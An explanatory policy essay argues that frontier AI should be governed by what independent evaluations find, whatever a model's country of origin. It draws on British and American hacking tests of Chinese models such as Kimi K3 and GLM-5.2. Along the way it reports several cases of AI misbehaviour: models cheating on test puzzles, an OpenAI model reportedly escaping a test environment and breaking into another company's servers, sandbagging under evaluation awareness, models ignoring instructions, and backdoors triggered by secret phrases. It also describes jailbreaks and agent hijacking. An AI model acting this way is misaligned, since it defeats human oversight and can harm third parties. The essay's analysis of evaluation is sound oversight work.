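# Evaluation capacity as the basis for governing frontier AI, wherever it is built

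## The argument that testing matters more than origin

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best known are large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, or Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, offer as chatbots, coding tools and agents that use a computer on their own. Governments want some control over these models because the skills that make a model useful to a programmer can also help someone break into a bank's computers, and because models sometimes do things that nobody asked for. There is much less agreement on what to base that control on. One view is that a government should treat a model according to what tests show it does, and give much less weight to which country or company made it. This requires evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, tests, access to models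 and standing institutions needed to run and repeat evaluations.

### Models, testers and tests

The frontier has no single legal definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines it as models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. An American executive order of 2023 instead covered "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that these terms are not synonyms.

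Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. A closed-weight model stays on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control, and everyone else can only send it requests. The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, a contrast that Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats as central to China's diplomacy. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The gap in ability is also small. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

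Developers test their own models. A third-party evaluator is an outside tester that the developer does not control. Some, such as METR, are private. The best-known public ones are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

An evaluation is an empirical test, and evaluators look for three properties. The first is capability, which is what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, testers put the Chinese model in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and measured how far it got through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

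Propensity is what a model does unprompted. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI gave models hacking puzzles, each with a hidden string to find and rules about what was out of bounds. Nobody told the models to cheat. Another language model read the transcripts and flagged every attempt to break the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer running the test. Every model sometimes tried to cheat.

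Safeguards are whatever stops users from getting harmful help, and the simplest way to test them is to ask for such help and count the refusals. When CAISI tested a DeepSeek model this way, the model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a 2026 Just Security article by a former State Department official.

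Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions made the split between the first two properties standard in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), under the names "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations". The split matters because a weak model may misbehave far more often than a very capable one. Safeguards that look strong on paper can still fail. In the tests that Bengio summarised in 2025, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A low score on a capability test may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough to draw out the model's full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, tools, a bigger computing budget or further training.

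### From a 2021 proposal to a 2026 dispute

The case for government testing is older than the current models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own infrastructure for measuring AI over time. They argued that governments tracked inflation and road traffic with regular statistics but learned about AI by occasionally consulting experts, which was too slow. They wanted governments to follow the example of a 2019 exercise in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

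They wanted governments to do much of this work in-house, so that officials could set the questions and get answers they could use, the public sector would gain people who understand the technology, and the government would depend less on outsiders. They warned that a government could end up paying for a measurement body that has no link to the people who make decisions. They also predicted that if nobody acted, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not, nasty surprises would lead to hurried laws, and private money would fund measurement schemes that suited private interests.

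The 2021 paper supports only part of this argument. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark limited government testers to what an ordinary customer could get and ruled out privileged access to a company's internal information. They also treated origin as relevant, since they intended the measurements partly for comparing the strength of different countries' AI industries.

The institutes that governments founded from 2023 went further on access. Britain set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It planned to combine broad automated tests, red-teaming (experts trying to break a model's safeguards) and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and with older tools such as internet search. By the time AISI published *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*,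 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with it to test their most advanced models, and it was also testing publicly available ones. In July 2026, the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) discussed AISI's measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. These measurements are close to the kind of statistic that the 2021 paper had asked governments to produce.

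*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3*, a comment published on 24 July 2026 by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, responds to three events. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a model that could compete with the latest American ones. China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members and none of the Western powers. And OpenAI's models had reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The comment argues that Washington and Beijing were both focused on who may have which AI, while the worrying news was about what a model had done. It concludes that where a model was built, or by whom, "tells us little" about how to govern it, and that the capacity to evaluate it is what matters.

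The comment made two recommendations for Britain. First, Britain should not copy the United States if it tightens restrictions on Chinese AI, because a ban would mainly hurt smaller British companies. These companies use cheap Chinese open-weight models because they cannot afford the largest American developers' prices. The comment cited an investor's estimate that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Second, Britain should use AISI's reputation to bring international discussion back to evaluation.

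The evidence for the claim is weaker than its wording suggests. The comment relies on AISI's cheating study, but all five models in that study came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports. A sample with no Chinese models cannot show that Chinese and American models need the same treatment. The study does show that coming from a leading American company does not guarantee good behaviour. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and inferred that the details of training, including alignment training, shape the behaviour a good deal. If so, it does matter who trained a model, but finding out how much it matters in a given case still requires testing the model.

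### Five premises

"Test the model, whoever made it" is a short slogan for an argument that needs several things to be true at once. Neither Chatham House nor Whittlestone and Clark lay it out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. A model's risk depends on its capabilities, propensities and safeguards more than on its origin.
2. Testers can get access to the model. With open weights this is easy once the developer publishes them. With a closed model, the developer decides whether testers get black-box access (inputs and outputs only) or white-box access (the internal workings too), and whether they get early access, meaning before the public release.
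3. Tests measure these properties well enough to decide on.
4. Governments, companies and the public can believe the testers.
5. Somebody can act on the result even when the developer is abroad.

The first premise is about models and the other four are mostly about institutions, so someone could accept the first and still reject the conclusion. The Chatham House comment asserts the first premise, relies on AISI's good reputation for the fourth, and does not explain who would act on a bad result.

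Several of these premises are now in doubt. On the third, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes or suspects it is being tested, may behave better than it otherwise would or perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. On the second, access to Chinese models may become harder. According to press reports that Chatham House cited in August 2026, Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights at all.

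### Other things governance could rest on

Governments already govern frontier AI on three other bases: where a model or its users come from, how much computing power went into training it, and which company is developing it. Each lets a government act at a different moment and leaves a different gap.

| Basis | What brings a rule into play | Earliest it can apply | What a government relying on it alone would miss |
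|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Nationality of the developer, user or chip buyer | Before training, through chips | Dangerous models built at home; weights that people have already downloaded |
| Training compute | Number of operations used in training | Before training | Ability that comes from better algorithms, copying, or more computing power at the time of use |
| Developing company | Size of the company's AI spending | Before training, and continuously after | Developers out of legal reach; low spenders; copies that others modify |
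| Evaluation | What a test finds | Once there is something to test | Harm during training; theft of research secrets; whatever the test fails to bring out |

The case for controls by origin is strongest for chips. A government that stops a rival from buying advanced processors acts before the rival's model exists, when there is nothing to test, and it does not need to predict which dangerous ability the model will have. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended this logic to computing power that Chinese companies rent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes new limits on remote access to advanced American chips and servers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires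 licences for five other countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would keep chips out of ill-intentioned hands and help protect America's lead.

Controls on the models themselves have gone worse. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government later reversed the decision on Fable 5. Part of the trouble is that export law assumes an item crosses a border. With a hosted model, the weights stay in the United States and access to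 capability crosses the border, as an article in Tech Policy Press puts it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, grant that a model with strong hacking ability could give a hostile state real advantages if its safeguards failed, and that export controls could be justifiable, but they think the policy fails anyway. After three years of chip controls, China had narrowed the gap, and Chinese open-weight models had gone from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to different models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with all the chips they wanted. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, says that Moonshot obtained access to advanced chips both directly and through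 data centres in Thailand. If he is right, that suggests the controls were poorly enforced as much as that they were useless. A more moderate view, in a different Just Security article, is that the controls slow China down but no longer determine who leads. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the United States had banned Chinese models in some procurement but had no general ban as of mid-October.

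None of this covers domestic models. The OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident ran on American chips in an American data centre, so no rule about foreigners would have applied to it.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU uses 10²⁵. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching 10²⁶ in that time would take about 530,000 chips.

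Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for using compute as a threshold. More compute tends to mean more capability, and so more potential for harm. Compute is also easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check it without learning any secrets, and small companies fall below the threshold automatically. No evaluation result has all of those features. But Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want a threshold to serve as a first filter that picks out which models deserve evaluation, not to determine which protective measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that thresholds for compute, capability and risk do different jobs and cannot replace each other.

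The filter has got worse since then. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which answers better the longer it computes before replying. It also released o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below 10²⁶. Computing power used when a model is run, or inference compute, does not count towards the thresholds, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to it. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's outputs, a method known as distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to reach comparable ability with much less compute.

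Progress in algorithms also makes a fixed compute threshold outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years at the slow rate, and under 3 × 10²² at the fast one. A regulator could keep up with the slow rate by lowering the threshold, but at the fast rate the threshold would soon miss the models it was meant for or, if lowered to match, catch a large part of the industry.

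Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law cover large developers instead of particular models. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, and they give good examples of problems that no test of any model would reveal: a spy steals a research secret, an employee sabotages a safety system, or a company quietly abolishes its own internal checks.

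The sharpest criticism of rules that depend on test results is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if the law applies only once someone finds one. Such properties, if they emerge, are also likely to do so during training, when they are hardest to measure.

The effect of company-based rules depends on what they require, and so far they require little. American states such as California have passed laws on frontier developers, but the advocacy group ARI notes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. In practice, such rules also have little effect abroad. An American statute with a $1 billion threshold does little to constrain a Chinese company with no American office, or someone who downloads that company's model weights and retrains them.

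The most serious objection shared by the rival approaches is that a model can be tested only after it exists. The Chatham House comment's leading example illustrates the problem. OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, before any outside tester would have seen them. The comment uses that timing to fault America's voluntary review of new models but does not address the fact that it also counts against outside evaluation. Testing partly trained models would help somewhat, but only if developers gave outside testers access that early.

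So testing probably cannot be the only basis for governance, but it does not have to be. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, compute or company size determines which models are tested, and the results determine how strictly each is governed. This also somewhat weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about incentives, because a developer gains nothing by not testing its model if an outsider will test every model above a certain size anyway. None of the other bases gives a reason to treat two models differently when they cost the same to train but one is much more dangerous.

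### Whether origin is a risk in itself

The main objection to the first premise is that origin decides which law binds the developer and who can put pressure on it. The clearest precedent is the US Commerce Department's June 2024 ban on products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, and antivirus software has deep access to its users' computers, so the department found the risk unacceptable however well the products worked. An article in Just Security suggests that the same reasoning could apply to Chinese AI developers with ties to the security services, in which case even perfect test results would not clear their models.

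The reply is that this confuses the size of a risk with the means of dealing with it. Two identical models are equally able to attack a power grid, whether they come from California or Beijing. An American regulator can summon the Californian company but not the Chinese one. That is a real difficulty, but it concerns the fifth premise, about who can act, and is no reason to think the Chinese model is more dangerous.

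This reply works well for open weights that someone runs on their own hardware. The developer cannot change that copy afterwards, and no data flows back. Testers can also find most of what might be suspicious about such a model. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The model's origin suggested which topics to try, but it took testing to find the problem. The exception is a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, which a tester could easily miss. A government that distrusts the developer has reason to worry about such a backdoor, so a clean test should reassure it less.

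The reply is much weaker for a hosted model. The developer, or a government with power over the developer, can read what users send and can change the model the day after it passes a test. This is almost the same as the Kaspersky situation. The risk comes from what the owner might do later, which a test of today's version does not measure, so origin affects the risk itself as well as enforcement. This applies to any foreign hosted model. A French ministry that uses an American one depends on American law in the same way.

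The Just Security article calls for tougher action against Chinese developers than Chatham House does, but it still puts testing first. It proposes one standard for American and foreign models, open or closed, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting it. It warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and that no ban can recall weights already on people's servers.

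## British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3

In July 2026 Britain and the United States published evidence of this kind about a Chinese model within a week of its release. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights on 27 July. At first people could use K3 only as a hosted service. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect the model or run their own copy until the weights were released.

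### Two tests of hacking ability

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to measure whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each of its 41 tasks uses a real vulnerability in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It usually does this in stages, and might make V8 run the faulty code, crash it, and then read and write memory that should be off limits. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the score is the share of all available "flags" that a model captures, with 16 kinds of flag for the different stages, so partial progress counts.

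K3 scored 32%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3's score reflects partial progress. It could often get partway into V8, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path. It measures whether a model can sustain a long operation, using what it learned or stole in one step to make the next one possible. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for the older Chinese model GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

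With one success in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try more than once. If the true rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who runs K3 twenty times has about an 88% chance of at least one complete attack.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real company would be harder to attack because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* therefore treats the complete run as evidence that K3 could finish the attack under test conditions, not as a measure of how reliably it could attack real companies.

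### The conditions of the comparison

K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests the institutes could run. Their published results cover only hacking, and CAISI placed K3 on its overall scale of hacking ability using only ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about one piece of software. CAISI placed other models using more tasks in more areas, so K3's placement has a wider margin of error.

The testers also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, separate from the refusals a developer trains into the model itself. Switching them off makes sense when measuring capability, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of skill, but the public versions of those models have the filters on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

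A weaker model can be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one if it refuses fewer requests. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. American models can have weak safeguards too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any topic) in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

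The apparent size of the gap also depends heavily on which American models K3 is compared with. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI had measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1%. Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. K3's 32% is not far below the scores of the other two models, which were publicly available. Small differences between the two assessments mean little, though, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other.

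### What testers can do with the weights

The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how much more a tester can do once it has a model's weights. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published the results on 17 July.

CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model partway through. CAISI chose not to use Z.ai's hosted service, warning that tests run through such services could give different results, especially on safeguards. To check that its copy worked properly, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

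It then tested mathematics, science, software engineering, hacking, safeguards, and resistance to agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

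GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on the harm the answer could do. It refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a crime. This difference helps explain why SaferAI saw no refusals on hacking tasks while CAISI saw many. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

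Such results are less reassuring for a model with downloadable weights, because users can remove its refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, estimates that doing this to GLM-5.2's more capable successor would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so its figures describe only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts and are a lower bound on the risk.

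Capability scores can be too low as well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

CAISI's earlier reports show how quickly a judgement about Chinese models goes out of date. In September 2025 it tested three models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow hijackers' instructions. Ten months later, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, although it held up less well than closed American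 models against attacks that CAISI developed specially. Anyone who had concluded in 2025 that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2, which is decent evidence for the first premise, that a model's origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

CAISI also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and both scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The Kimi version that completed a simulated network attack came eight months after K2 Thinking.

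### One scale for every model

These tests produce percentages that are difficult to compare, because a model that scores 60% on a hard test may be better than one that scores 80% on an easy test. CAISI addresses this with item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and uses all the results at once to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty.

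CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On the scale that it publishes, this comes to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A gap in ability is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in their ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. A model 400 points ahead has ten times the odds of solving any task, and one 800 points ahead has a hundred times.

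CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1). If DeepSeek solves a task 20% of the time, its odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 3.5, which is a success rate of about 78%. On an easier task that DeepSeek solves 80% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 98% of the time.

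The page with those two scores describes the scale as three times the odds for every 200 points. Three is rounded from 3.16, the factor that gives ten times the odds over 400 points. Using exactly three would change the 78% to 76%. The uncertainty in the scores has a larger effect. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, and if the errors are independent, the gap could be about 40 points larger or smaller, which puts GPT-5.5 between 74% and 82% on the harder task.

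The gap between two models' odds of success can be much smaller than 14 times on benchmark totals. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.4 times as high. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty, and both models solve the easiest and fail the hardest, which brings their totals closer together. The formula also assumes a single underlying ability, so it hides cases where a model is much better at puzzles than at hacking. The single number is useful for tracking a trend, but an official who wants to know whether a model can break into a hospital's computers should look at the hacking results.

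### How far behind the Chinese models are

Officials often want to know how many months Chinese models are behind American ones, and the answer depends a lot on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, such as PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. A developer can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not. Clark suspected from K3's brittleness that Moonshot had tuned it to common benchmarks at some expense to its more general ability.

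AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. It matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates. The open models of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

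In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a separate index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Who measured | Open model | What they compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, partly private tests | About 8 |
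| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | About 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 |

Excluding the developer's own figure, estimates of the lag behind American models range from about 4 to 8 months. Much of the spread probably comes from measuring different skills. All the estimates also depend on release dates, so if an American company holds back a finished model for three months, its Chinese rivals look three months closer than they are.

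The private security firm Irregular also tested K3, running its own copy of the model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested that solved a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires original research on real targets. Overall, K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best closed models, mostly because it was less reliable over long operations. The two governments found much the same. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also agrees with CAISI in placing that model near GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

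The K3 result went out of date three weeks after publication, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That was Z.ai's own figure, but outside tests also found the model capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete attacks by itself and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest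 in that conclusion, though CAISI's finding supports the part about capability.

### A test result as a claim of dominance

Whether people believe a tester depends partly on what its own government does with the results. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements support a narrower claim. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but a lead of several months is not dominance, and being less capable does not make a model dangerous to rely on. The findings on hijacking and jailbreaks were relevant to that danger, but they covered only three models.

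The 2025 report found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In the 2026 evaluation, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

American politicians have since used such results to make nearly the opposite point. The House Homeland Security Committee argued in November 2026 that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in critical areas, above all hacking. Its main example was that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview five months later. That gap is hardly different from six months, but a model that far behind could now do more.

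Chinese readers have reasons to distrust this body of work. *Red Lines* (2026) is a report on the security risks of Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The introduction to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), describes the alleged threats as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. That suspicion is easier to hold because CAISI's job is to advance American leadership as well as to test models.

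Still, CAISI's reports include many findings that do not help the American side, such as DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. When a model's weights are open, others can also check CAISI's results. A laboratory in Shanghai, for example, can download the same weights and repeat every public test. Most evaluations of closed models cannot be checked this freely, because the developer decides who gets access.

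### Behaviour that a developer hides

The tests of K3 measured how well it could hack when told to. They did not look for behaviour that Moonshot might have planted, and no score on them could show whether there was any. The CAISI report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives a mild example of how behaviour can depend on something a tester may not think to vary. When asked about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% when asked in English. A tester who worked only in English would have called it relatively uncensored.

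Testers have an obvious reason to vary the language of their prompts, but a secret phrase is much harder to find. Suppose a developer trained a model to write sabotaged code whenever it saw a particular sequence of five words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ such sequences, and a tester trying a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. Having the weights helps, because a tester can examine what happens inside the network as well as its answers, but nobody can read a network's parameters the way a programmer reads source code.

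Britain spent a decade working on a similar problem with telecoms equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, whose staff held British security clearances and examined the source code of products meant for British networks. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior British cyber security official reported on the centre's work.

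In its early reports, the board was satisfied that the arrangement had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. In 2018 it offered only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had examined was used to build the software running in the networks. In 2019 the board reported no material progress on the problems raised the year before. It described base-station software that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, making it very hard to know whether a security fix had reached every copy. The defects looked like the result of bad engineering, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think that the Chinese state had caused them.

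The testing worked in that it found serious flaws that an attacker from any country could have used, but it never settled whether Britain could trust Huawei. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was American sanctions, not the discovery of a hidden backdoor by the centre in Banbury. The sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chip technology and left the National Cyber Security Centre unable to vouch for future products.

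An open-weight model avoids an important problem with testing Huawei's equipment, which was matching the code in the laboratory to the code in the network. A user can check that a downloaded file is identical to the one CAISI tested. But the model is harder to test in other ways, because Britain has less information and less influence over the supplier. Huawei gave the centre its source code and wanted to keep British customers, so the board could press it for improvements. Moonshot has given Britain nothing comparable about how it trained K3. If ten years with the source code and the supplier's cooperation could not produce confidence about intentions, a week of hacking tests will not either. This is a fair argument for a power station or a defence ministry to give some weight to a model's origin even after a clean test, but it has much less force for a startup that wants a cheap model to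 sort customer emails.

### What a government can do about released weights

If K3 had done as well in July as the best American models and taken over V8 on half the tasks, the British and American governments would have had four days to ask Moonshot to withhold the weights. They had no obvious way to compel a company in Beijing to do so.

Persuasion may not be hopeless, though. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. The delay was voluntary, and Z.ai then released the weights even though it had acknowledged, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model afterward. The American government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly did not cover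 open models at the time.

AISI notes that after a release, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. A government can still keep the model out of its own offices, and it could forbid domestic cloud companies from offering it. Private copies are much harder to control because, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from.

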